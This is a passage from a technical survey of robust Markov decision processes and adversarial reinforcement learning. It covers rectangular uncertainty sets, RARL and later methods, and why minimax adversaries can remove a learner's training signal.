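In many real problems, a single unknown affects several states at once. Even finding the worst case for one given policy may then be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues, that uses a map of $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. The protagonist has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the protagonist away from home. The probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out. This links the states, because if the protagonist always goes from one town to a second, it can never go to the second from any other town.

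Under the rule, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps, so the return is at least $1/(1-\beta^n)$, or 1.54 for ten towns and β = 0.9. The adversary can reach that minimum only if the map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore also decide whether such a trip exists. That problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every map, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

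### Why rectangular sets are pessimistic

Rectangularity avoids this difficulty by letting the adversary combine bad conditions that could never occur together. A drone that flies out and back in a steady wind has a headwind on only one leg, but a rectangular set that allows a headwind in each state lets the adversary impose one on both legs.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball of models around a best guess with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Similarly, a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of the cube around it. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where many probabilities are far from the best guess at the same time. Volume doesn't measure how much return a policy loses, but the adversary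 picks the worst model rather than a random one. For any fixed policy, it can find that model at an extreme point of a rectangular set, so the corners matter far more than a typical model does.

One way to reduce the pessimism is to link the states through shared factors. Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that all transition probabilities are fixed mixtures of a few uncertain factors, and that the adversary picks each factor separately. They can still compute optimal robust policies efficiently, and in their experiments these policies did better than policies computed for a state-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the best-guess model.

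*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), offers a different explanation for that success. If rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor set gives the same answers as the smallest rectangular set containing it. The advantage in the experiments must therefore come from tighter limits in each state. The link between states, which the construction was designed to capture, does not affect the worst case.

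They also prove that, in general, choosing a different set can't avoid this pessimism if the problem is to be solved one state at a time. For a method based on a Bellman equation to evaluate policies correctly for all rewards, the set must be rectangular or have the same extreme points as a rectangular set. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 include the related result that a closed convex set must be state-rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, a single policy is optimal for all probability distributions over starting states.

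Another option is to give up the Bellman equation. In their 2025 paper on balls of models, Kumar and colleagues give the adversary one error budget for the whole problem. For any fixed split of the budget across states and actions, the uncertainty set is rectangular and the worst case is easy to find, so they only need to search over splits. They argue that the known hardness proof does not apply to these balls because it needs sets with many separate constraints. Their argument removes one reason to think the problem is intractable but does not prove that it is easy. Their algorithms did clearly outperform brute-force search.

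### When every policy ties

A rectangular set makes the worst case computable, but it doesn't make it informative. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and β = 0.9. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward, and the other state gives a reward of 1 per step. From the rewarding state, the agent stays or returns to the starting state with equal probability. From the starting state, action $a_1$ leads to the rewarding state with probability ξ and action $a_2$ with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

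| ξ | Value of always choosing $a_1$ | Value of always choosing $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

Action $a_2$ is better in every model in the set except ξ = 0, where the agent can never reach the only state that gives a reward. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of zero and is optimal under the minimax rule, including one that always chooses the worse action.

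Abate and colleagues use dominance to break such ties. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, and prove that one always exists for state-rectangular sets. In the example, it is the policy that always chooses $a_2$.

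Their algorithm starts with robust value iteration and keeps all the policies that tie for the best worst case. If there is more than one, it runs value iteration again over these policies only, using the most favourable transition probabilities, and keeps the best. If several are still left, it compares how fast their values rise as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best. The last tie-breaker is how slowly their values fall as the probabilities move back from the best case.

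The tests of this method used grids where an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent has two actions for each direction. One slips with a fixed probability and the other with at most that probability, so the two are equally good in the worst case. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, mostly picked whichever action came first in the input file. It chose the action that may slip less often in 85 to 90% of states when that action came first, and in 21 to 23% when it came second. After the additional best-case run, the figure was 100% in every test. On the largest grids, with 10,000 states, that run added about five or six seconds to a computation of roughly fifty seconds.

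This repair works only for exact ties. In the earlier maze table, where moving about without reaching the goal loses 10 points, staying put is the only policy with a worst case of zero, so it is also best-effort and the method selects it. If moving loses no points, all three policies tie. Both ways of searching then dominate staying put, and neither dominates the other, so both are best-effort. The additional best-case run would settle this tie optimistically, choosing to head straight for the goal because its best case is 100, compared with 70 for the patient search. Leximin would choose the patient search.

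### A planner that already has the set

These are all planning methods. They take a list of states, the rewards and a complete uncertainty set, and compute a policy without any trials. The second run of value iteration calculates that $a_2$ is the better action, so the agent doesn't first have to reach the rewarding state by chance. A learning agent facing ξ = 0 would get zero reward whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from.

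The set of possible transition probabilities has to come from data or judgement. If it contains the true probabilities with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its guaranteed return with probability at least 95%. More data allow a smaller set and usually a better guarantee. Users can tell from the result when the set is too large to give a useful guarantee, but not when it is too small to contain the true probabilities.

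Value iteration also needs an estimate for every state, which is impossible when there are millions of them. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014) instead approximates the values with a weighted sum of a few features of the state, and fits the weights to simulated experience. After each robust update, the method projects the result back onto what the features can express. This projection can undo the contraction, so the convergence proof also assumes that no model in the set makes a transition much more likely than it was in the simulated data (at most about 1.11 times as likely when β = 0.9). The proof therefore doesn't cover an adversary that can introduce events the simulation never produced. The method learns from samples, but its adversary is still a minimum over a set of models specified in advance.

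## Adversarial reinforcement learning: training both sides

Robust control and robust Markov decision processes derive the worst case from a model. Without a model, the adversary has to find damaging conditions by trial and error, just as the protagonist has to find good actions. What the adversary has learned so far determines the conditions the protagonist trains under.

### A disturber that learns

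Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (first presented in 2000), carried the H∞ game over to a learning agent. They kept the energy penalty from control theory but wrote it as a reward:

$$q = r(x, u) + \gamma^2 \|w\|^2$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for state $x$ and control $u$, and $w$ is the disturbance. The second term rewards the protagonist for withstanding a disturbance, which in a zero-sum game is the same as penalizing the adversary for causing one.

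Three components learn at once, and none of them requires a model of the system. A critic estimates the value of each state, an actor chooses the control, and a disturber chooses the disturbance, with random noise added to both choices. Much as in policy-gradient methods, the actor moves towards variations that do better than the critic predicted, and the disturber towards those that do worse.

On a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear, the learned policies came close to the solution of the Riccati equation. The harder task was to swing a 1 kg pendulum up from below and balance it. Under the original conditions, a standard learned controller needed fewer swings than the robust one. When Morimoto and Doya tripled the pendulum's weight and raised the friction thirtyfold, the standard controller failed, but the robust one still swung the pendulum up.

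They also reported that, as in control theory, no suitable policy exists if γ is too small. In the linear task, they started from a controller that already stabilised the pendulum, so that learning itself would be stable.

### Taking turns

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks and simulated robots. The method, usually called RARL, treats errors in a simulator as missing forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, forces applied at the simulated robot's feet can imitate the extra friction. The adversary learns which forces reduce the robot's performance the most.

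The game is zero-sum, and both players observe the state and act at every time step. Training goes as follows:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the protagonist learns. Both still act, but the optimiser uses the recorded runs to update only the protagonist. This step repeats for a set number of updates, with fresh runs each time.
3. The protagonist's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns in the same way from its own actions and rewards.
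4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the last pair of policies is the result.

The designer chooses where the adversary can push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues saw the maximum force as a way to control how cautious the training is. At zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, and higher settings concentrate training on worse outcomes. They warned that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding. They left it to the designer to set a limit low enough to avoid these problems.

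They compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs it.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
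| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

With an adversary, the best policy improved by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, but was slightly worse on Swimmer and Hopper. The average over all 50 policies was higher with an adversary on all four of the harder tasks. On Swimmer and Hopper, the adversary seems to have made bad runs rarer without improving the best run. Learning therefore benefited from an opponent that had no incentive to help.

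RARL policies also performed better when the torso's mass or the friction differed from training, and when a new adversary trained against each finished policy. The last result is less surprising, because only the RARL policies had already trained against an adversary. More importantly, the baseline trained without disturbances, so the comparison cannot show whether random forces would have worked as well as those from a learning adversary.

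### Overfitting to one opponent

In the game with two doors, the adversary's best strategy is to toss a coin. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues suspected in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that a single neural-network adversary can't randomize in an equivalent way. Their example is a robot walking east in a strong wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the wind at each step doesn't help much, since the noise averages out. The robot needs to expect a wind that blows steadily from the north on some runs and steadily from the south on others.

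As a remedy, they trained several adversaries from different random starts and drew one for each run. If the protagonist learns to cancel one adversary's wind, another can gain by blowing the opposite way. After each batch of runs, the protagonist and all the adversaries update at the same time.

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues paired each protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against the unfamiliar ones. Those trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and the unfamiliar ones. A high reward at the end of adversarial training can therefore be misleading.

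They then measured the average reward on robots whose body parts had unfamiliar combinations of friction, with ten training runs per method:

| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomization performed best on two tasks but did badly on HalfCheetah, where the policy had specialised in low friction at the expense of other conditions. After the researchers chose a better range of friction values, it became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

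On another set of Hopper tests, which varied the torso's mass and the overall friction, training against a single adversary lowered the average reward from 1182 to 1094, which conflicts with the 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues guessed that the results differed because their adversary added small amounts to the protagonist's own motor commands, while Pinto and colleagues had chosen the points of attack by hand. Performance on Hopper peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because each adversary gets less training when the total amount of experience is fixed.

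### How taking turns can wreck a solvable game

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the alternating scheme to linear systems with quadratic costs, where the right answer is known. Their main example has one state variable. With signs changed for readability, it is

$$x' = 2.7x - 0.45u + 0.15w, \qquad \text{cost per step } x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2$$

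Let the protagonist play $u = kx$ and the adversary $w = \ell x$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by

$$c = 2.7 - 0.45k + 0.15\ell$$

and the system is stable if $c$ lies between −1 and 1. The game has a saddle point at $k = 5.50$ and $\ell = 0.88$, where $c$ is a comfortable 0.36. Nothing about the task is impossible.

Suppose training starts with $k = 4.6$. Without an adversary, $c = 0.63$, so this looks like a reasonable first controller. If $k$ stays fixed while the adversary learns, the adversary reaches the edge of stability, $c = 1$, at $\ell = 2.47$. At that point, each step adds $1 + 4.6^2 = 22.2$ per unit of squared deviation to the protagonist's state and control cost, while the adversary's penalty is only 12.6. The adversary therefore gains at every step, and because the deviation does not decay at $c = 1$, its total gain has no limit. Gradient updates lead it into the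 unstable region.

With $k = 6.6$, the edge is at $\ell = -4.87$. The adversary would incur a penalty of 49.1 there to inflict a loss of 44.6, so it stops earlier, at $\ell = -2.56$. Zhang and colleagues call a controller like this robustly stabilising. The general condition is that the H∞ norm, the worst-case amplification of disturbances weighted by their penalty, stays below 1. In this example any $k$ between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 meet the stricter condition.

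Even from a good start, training can fail if the players take turns greedily. Suppose the protagonist starts at $k = 6.6$, and the adversary trains fully to $\ell = -2.56$ and is then held fixed while the protagonist learns. The protagonist's cost per step is now $(1 + k^2 - 13.6)x^2$, because the adversary's penalty counts as the protagonist's gain. Once $k$ falls below 3.55, this cost is negative, so the protagonist benefits from larger deviations and learns to stop controlling the system. It reaches the edge of stability at $k = 2.92$.

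Whether training converges depends on the starting controller and the order of updates. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' results for starting controllers that are robustly stabilising.

| Update scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Both players train fully in turn | Can destabilise the system, as above |
| One small protagonist step, then the adversary trains fully | Provably converges to the saddle point |
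| One protagonist step, then several adversary steps | Failed in some simulations |
| One step each in turn | Worked well in simulations, without a proof |
| Both players step simultaneously | Usually worked in simulations, without a proof |

In the provably convergent scheme, the controller remains robustly stabilising after every step, so the adversary always has a finite best reply. The guaranteed convergence is slow, with error shrinking in proportion to one over the number of protagonist updates. When the initial controller was not robustly stabilising, the schemes worked only some of the time.

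To repair a bad starting controller, Zhang and colleagues first adjusted it to reduce its worst-case amplification, ignoring the adversary, until it met the condition. After they did this to the controller with $k = 4.6$, training converged even when the controller and adversary alternated single steps. Morimoto and Doya did a less careful version of this when they began with a ready-made stabilising controller.

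The paper's reviewers (NeurIPS, 2020) noted that real systems are rarely linear everywhere, and that if the system's matrices are known, classical methods might produce a robust controller without adversarial training. The runaway gains also depend on an adversary that is penalized for the energy it uses but has no cap. In the 2017 robot tasks, the adversary had a cap and no energy penalty, so the protagonist could not gain reward from the adversary's penalties. The examples are best read as a proof that alternating training can fail even when a good solution exists and both players have exact gradients.

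In the door game, players who always switch to the best reply cycle forever, although their average behaviour can approach the coin toss. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), the average policy from a standard method for such one-shot games approaches a saddle point, but it is harder to ensure that the last policy converges. RARL returns its last policy. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proved that alternating policy gradients can approximate a saddle point in a broad class of multi-step games, given suitable step sizes, exploration and regularisation.

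### Failed learning or an impossible task?

When adversarial training collapses, the learning curve does not show whether the adversary was too strong for any policy or the training missed a policy that would have worked. Suppose the boat can correct its position by at most 1 per step. If the adversary can push the boat by 2, it can drive the boat at least 1 further off course every step, and no learning algorithm can prevent this. If the adversary can push by only 0.5, a boat that starts on course can always stay within 0.5 of it, so any failure to learn this is due to the learning algorithm.

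The surest way to tell whether a task is unsolvable or the learning has failed is to find a policy that works. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) ran RARL on five simulated systems for which they could also compute a robust linear controller. On two randomly generated systems, RARL did better under ordinary conditions, with average losses of 27 and 147, compared with 253 and 199 for the linear controller. Under worst-case disturbances within the permitted bounds, RARL became unstable on both systems. The linear controller remained stable, so the tasks were solvable and the fault lay in the learning. On a cart with a pole and on a quadrotor, RARL held up about as well as the linear controller.

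Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, suggested that one reason for such failures is that, in a system that is hard to stabilise, learning to be a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. An adversary can topple a double pendulum with a push at almost any moment, while the policy must respond correctly in every state to keep it balanced, so the adversary gets ahead when both train for the same amount of time.

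They responded by constraining both players with a condition from control theory. A function $F$ of the state acts as a kind of stored energy, and on average it must satisfy

$$F(s') - F(s) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \|w\| - \|r\|\right)$$

The disturbance $w$ supplies energy, the reward signal $r$ removes it, and λ limits the amplification, much as γ does in H∞ control. Both players' objectives penalise any violation, which pushes the protagonist towards stability and discourages the adversary from changes that would destroy it. The guarantee does not carry over fully to the implementation, because the theory requires $F$ to be non-negative, while the implementation fits $F$ to advantage estimates, which are often negative.

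The method still did well in tests. Zhai and colleagues tested each policy with 100 combinations of masses for two body parts and counted the combinations in which it failed less than 2% of the time. On Hopper, the count was 38 with the constraint, 20 for RARL and 15 without an adversary. On the double pendulum, the counts were 44, 41 and 36.

They also raised the adversary's maximum force step by step. On both pendulum tasks, RARL's results fell sharply beyond a certain force, while the constrained method tolerated stronger adversaries. HalfCheetah, which is naturally steady, was barely affected. The final tests varied the masses, not the adversary, so they show that the constraint made training work, but not whether any policy could have withstood the strongest adversary at full force. RARL may have failed on the pendulums partly because training broke down and partly because no policy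 could have withstood the adversary.

### Methods since 2025

The 2017 scheme is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating training, with a newer optimiser, to small unmanned aircraft. Most newer methods keep the two learning players but change what the adversary is rewarded for.

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards the adversary for the ratio of the protagonist's cost to the squared size of the disturbance. If the adversary doubles all its forces, the denominator quadruples, so its reward rises only if the cost more than quadruples. The method does not require choosing a penalty on disturbance energy in advance, but it lacks the formal guarantee that H∞ control provides.

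They trained each method 20 times and tested it with constant sideways forces. At force 4, a double pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with their method and in 54% to 100% with the other methods in the main comparison. On a single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode, their method had no advantage, and plain RARL had the lowest average cost both without a force and under the largest one.

Lee and Lee also trained a controller against random forces, a comparison missing from the 2017 paper. On the double pendulum, this controller did better than one trained against RARL's learned adversary when the test force was 2 or less, and in eight of nine combinations of masses. RARL did better only under stronger forces. Training against the ratio-based adversary worked better than training against random forces at every force level, so a learned adversary can help if something restrains it.

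Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, address wasted experience and unstable learning separately. They plotted the states that a simulated walker visited under adversarial training and found many in which it was low, tilted and hardly moving. To avoid such states, they subtracted from the adversary's reward a risk term that grows when, for instance, the torso drops below a set height. The adversary then gains less reward by continuing to attack a walker that is already falling. When they instead made the adversary attack harder in those states, training became badly unstable.

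Wu and colleagues' other change is to add a small penalty for disagreement between the two critics. Many current algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overoptimism. Under attack, however, the two estimates can differ widely, and the lower one is then far too pessimistic.

The experiments compared the combined method, RACER, with RARL and three successors: MixedNE-LD (2020), which adds noise to the updates to escape poor equilibria; CAT (2022), which follows a preset schedule of adversary strength; and QARL (2024), which makes the adversary gradually more rational. A new adversary then learned to attack each finished policy. The table shows the resulting rewards over five training runs.

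| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but most of its leads over the next-best method are uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. RARL did better than MixedNE-LD and CAT on all four tasks and better than QARL on two, so nine years of refinements have brought less progress on this test than the individual papers might suggest. Performance dropped when Wu and colleagues removed either of their two changes. The risk term mainly sped up early learning, when the walker falls most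 easily, and the critic penalty mainly made training steadier.

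## Why an adversary paid for failure does not teach

Dennis and colleagues objected that a minimax adversary is not rewarded for responding to the learner's skill, that its objective can end up scoring good and bad policies the same, and that the learner may get no training signal. These three claims rest on different assumptions, so each needs its own proof, and answering one may not answer the others.

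### One reply to every learner

Write $J(\pi, L)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $L$, and $m$ for the lowest return possible on any level. On an unsolvable level $L_0$ every policy gets exactly $m$, so for every policy $\pi$ and every level $L$

$$J(\pi, L_0) = m \le J(\pi, L)$$

The unsolvable level is therefore a best response to every policy, whether a beginner's or an expert's. Once an adversary has found it, the adversary can keep building it without observing the protagonist and still get the maximum reward.

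Against a beginner that fails everywhere, the adversary earns as much reward for an open room as for a sealed goal, so it could offer useful practice without losing any reward. But it has no incentive to do so, and in practice its reward tends to favor the sealed goal. Most learning agents give every action some probability, so they occasionally reach a goal by luck if there is a route to it within the time limit. Each lucky success lowers the adversary's reward, and only an unsolvable level rules such successes out.

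### A worst case that all policies share

If the uncertainty set contains $L_0$, every policy has the same worst-case return $m$, so all of them tie under the minimax rule, as in the maze when moves carry no penalty.

Something similar can happen even when the hardest level is partly solvable. Suppose the best possible return on that level is 0.2. No policy can then guarantee more than 0.2, so any policy that earns at least 0.2 on every level is optimal under the minimax rule, even if it could have earned 1 on some of them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. There is always a minimax policy that does as well as possible on the levels the adversary chooses and, on every other level, earns the smallest achievable return that is at least as high as its return on the adversary's levels.

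In an example by Dennis and colleagues, the outcome is worse than a tie. They count scores of 75 to 100 as success and scores of −1 to 0 as failure.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −1 |

Only policy B succeeds, on the one level where success is possible. The minimax rule still picks policy A, because A's worst score is 0 and B's is −1. It would pick A even if B scored a million on the first level and lost a thousandth of a point on the second. A designer maximising the expected score would choose A only if the second level had a probability above 99%.

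Small penalties for failed attempts are common in practice, since trying uses time and energy and may break something. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of them locked. The protagonist doesn't know where the bowl is and must decide whether to try to get it, with a penalty for failing. At equilibrium the adversary uses the locked cabinet at least some of the time, and the protagonist's policy is a poor one for a world in which the bowl is always within reach, where it should try every time.

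### How the training signal vanishes

Neither proof so far involves learning. An adversary that isn't rewarded for helping might still provide useful practice by accident, so we also need to know what a policy-gradient learner gets from a level it almost never solves.

Suppose the reward $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the protagonist's solve rate is $p$. For each run, let $s$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, with respect to the policy's parameters. This vector, called the score, shows which parameter changes would make the run more likely. Its average over all runs is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The gradient of the solve rate is therefore

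$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] = \mathbb{E}[(r - p)\,s]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the root mean squares, and the variance of a success-or-failure reward is $p(1-p)$. So

$$\|\nabla p\| \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly small changes in the policy's parameters alter the probabilities of its runs. Its square is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which *AWPO* (2025) uses to analyse the same kind of gradient in language models. If $\sigma$ stays finite, the gradient vanishes as $p$ goes to 0. It also vanishes as $p$ goes to 1, because a learner that always succeeds has nothing to correct.

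The table shows four levels for a protagonist of moderate skill, with the sensitivity set to 1 on each. The last column gives the chance that 16 tries at a level all succeed or all fail.

| Level | Solve rate $p$ | Adversary's payoff $1-p$ | Signal bound $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | All 16 tries end alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Maze with a door | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.3% |
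| Long maze | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The adversary picks the sealed goal, the only level with no signal. Making a level harder raises the adversary's payoff at any solve rate, but it raises the signal bound only when the solve rate is above one half. Below one half, it lowers the bound, so the adversary's objective conflicts with the learner's. A minimax adversary has no incentive to stop at one half.

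The last column matters for methods that compare several tries at the same task, such as GRPO, a common way to train language models. GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) point out that a group produces no update when all its tries end alike, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for $G$ tries. They also show that the GRPO gradient equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the distance between the average score of successful tries and that of failed ones. This distance depends on the model and the task, so $p$ alone does not determine how much a learner learns from a level.

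*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) notes that longer training doesn't help on a level with a solve rate of exactly zero. It may even do harm, because language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without a reward signal, that penalty alone determines the updates and pulls the model back toward the original.

### A ceiling, not a promise

A high value of $p(1-p)$ doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Suppose a door opens at random in half of all runs, whatever the agent does. The solve rate is one half, which maximizes the bound, but the true gradient is zero because the policy doesn't affect the outcome.

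*GenEnv* (2025) proves a lower limit that is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, but it applies to the average squared length of the noisy gradient estimates from single runs. With the random door, these estimates are large but cancel out. *R1-Code-Interpreter* gives an upper limit on the squared length of estimates from groups of tries, but its proof treats the rewards and the scores as independent, which they generally aren't. With two tries at a single choice that succeeds 10% of the time, the true value is nearly three times the stated limit. If the scores have a fixed maximum length, the estimates still vanish as $p$ goes to 0. This supports the only claim the objection relies on, that a solve rate near zero means a weak signal.

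Some experimental evidence also supports using the spread of rewards to choose training tasks. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to predict this spread for mathematics problems that the main model had not yet tried, and mostly chose those with a high predicted spread. On a collection of over 3 million problems, five language models trained this way reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO with 28% to 64% fewer updates. The collection was fixed and there was no adversary, so the experiment supports the link between spread and learning but doesn't test the objection.

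### If there are no unsolvable levels

The argument assumes that unsolvable levels are available, that the adversary finds them, and that reward is sparse. Much of it fails if the first assumption is false. Without the sealed goal, the adversary in the table picks the long maze. The signal bound there is 0.22, lower than in the open room but not zero, so the protagonist can improve. Once the protagonist solves the long maze more often than the maze with a door, the adversary switches to the maze with a door. The adversary's choice now depends on the protagonist's skill, which produces a kind of curriculum, although it starts with the hardest level.

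This works only if the protagonist has a realistic chance of solving the hardest level. Suppose a maze has 20 two-way forks, and one wrong turn ends the run. A protagonist that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs, and the signal bound is 0.001. The level is solvable, but a beginner could hardly tell it from an unsolvable one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the exact gradient can shrink exponentially with the length of a task. In its example, the best policy always takes the same action. For a policy that takes this action at most a quarter of the time, the gradient in long tasks of length $H$ is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, so every four extra steps cut the bound to a third.

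Unsolvable levels may be only the extreme case of a wider problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained minimax adversaries to select mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese, and the resulting policies performed badly everywhere. Most of the selected mazes were unsolvable, but the paper's proposed explanation is that the policies never received any reward on the levels they trained on, whether or not a better policy could have.

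### While the adversary is still learning

An adversary that starts with random parameters has not yet learned to wall off the goal, so training begins much like domain randomization. The adversary then builds fewer of the levels that the protagonist usually solves and more of those it usually fails. The protagonist can therefore face gradually harder tasks until the adversary discovers unsolvable levels.

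Such a curriculum is accidental, because it depends on the adversary optimizing its objective poorly. Training the adversary for longer, or with a better algorithm, ends the curriculum sooner.

The levels an adversary generates also don't have to progress from easy to hard. In *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (2020), a learning generator first produced complex, unsolvable levels, then simple solvable ones and finally very easy ones. Its objective was partly collaborative, which gave it an incentive to produce solvable levels. A pure minimax adversary has no such incentive. Dennis and colleagues had similar trouble with an alternative design for their maze builder, which filled the grid square by square with the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Even with an adversary trained to maximise regret, the mazes that agents learned to solve had an average path length of about 2, compared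 with about 15 under the usual design. They suspected that random choices produced too many impossible mazes at the start, leaving both the agents and the adversary with nothing to learn from.

A designer can also stop the adversary from concentrating on a single task. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) uses a teacher whose reward is the negative of the student's return, so the game is zero-sum. But the teacher only chooses from a fixed list of tasks. The student first practises each task without the teacher, every task keeps a minimum probability of being chosen, and the teacher gets a bonus for spreading its choices.

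If the bonus equals $h$ times the entropy of the teacher's choices, a standard measure of how spread out they are, the teacher's best strategy gives each level a probability proportional to $e^{(1-p)/h}$. With $h = 0.5$, the open room gets 6% of the training, the maze with a door 21%, the long maze 35% and the sealed goal 38%. The sealed goal is unsolvable, but the other 62% of the training takes place on levels that can teach something.

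On tasks in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds, the method's average score was 0.527, against 0.493 for the best rival. It did best on the tasks of medium difficulty, at 0.46 against 0.34, and did worse than most rivals on the easy ones. People solved the hard tasks 46% of the time, so the list was not full of impossible tasks. The experiment shows that a teacher rewarded for failure can produce a useful curriculum, but this teacher had safeguards that meant two premises of the objection did not apply.

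### If reward is not sparse

With graded rewards, the solve rate is no longer the right measure, because learning depends on whether different attempts earn different rewards, not on whether those rewards are high or low. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the size of the gradient for a given prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power ⅔. The constant depends on output length and on how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. In three of the seven datasets they studied, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning raised those rewards little.

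Graded rewards can therefore produce a gradient even in a sealed maze, but what the agent learns from them may not be useful. If it is rewarded for getting closer to the goal, it may only learn to press against the nearest wall. If every step is penalized instead, it learns to stand still, as in the (0, 0) against (100, −1) example.

Minimax adversaries can still help a great deal when they make a task harder without making progress impossible. In the 2017 experiments, simulated walking robots earned reward at every step for moving forward, so a robot that stumbled under attack could still learn which movements carried it further. This steady reward and the cap on the adversary's forces help to explain why the robots learned well from an opponent that was rewarded for their failures.

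### Is the uncertainty set at fault?

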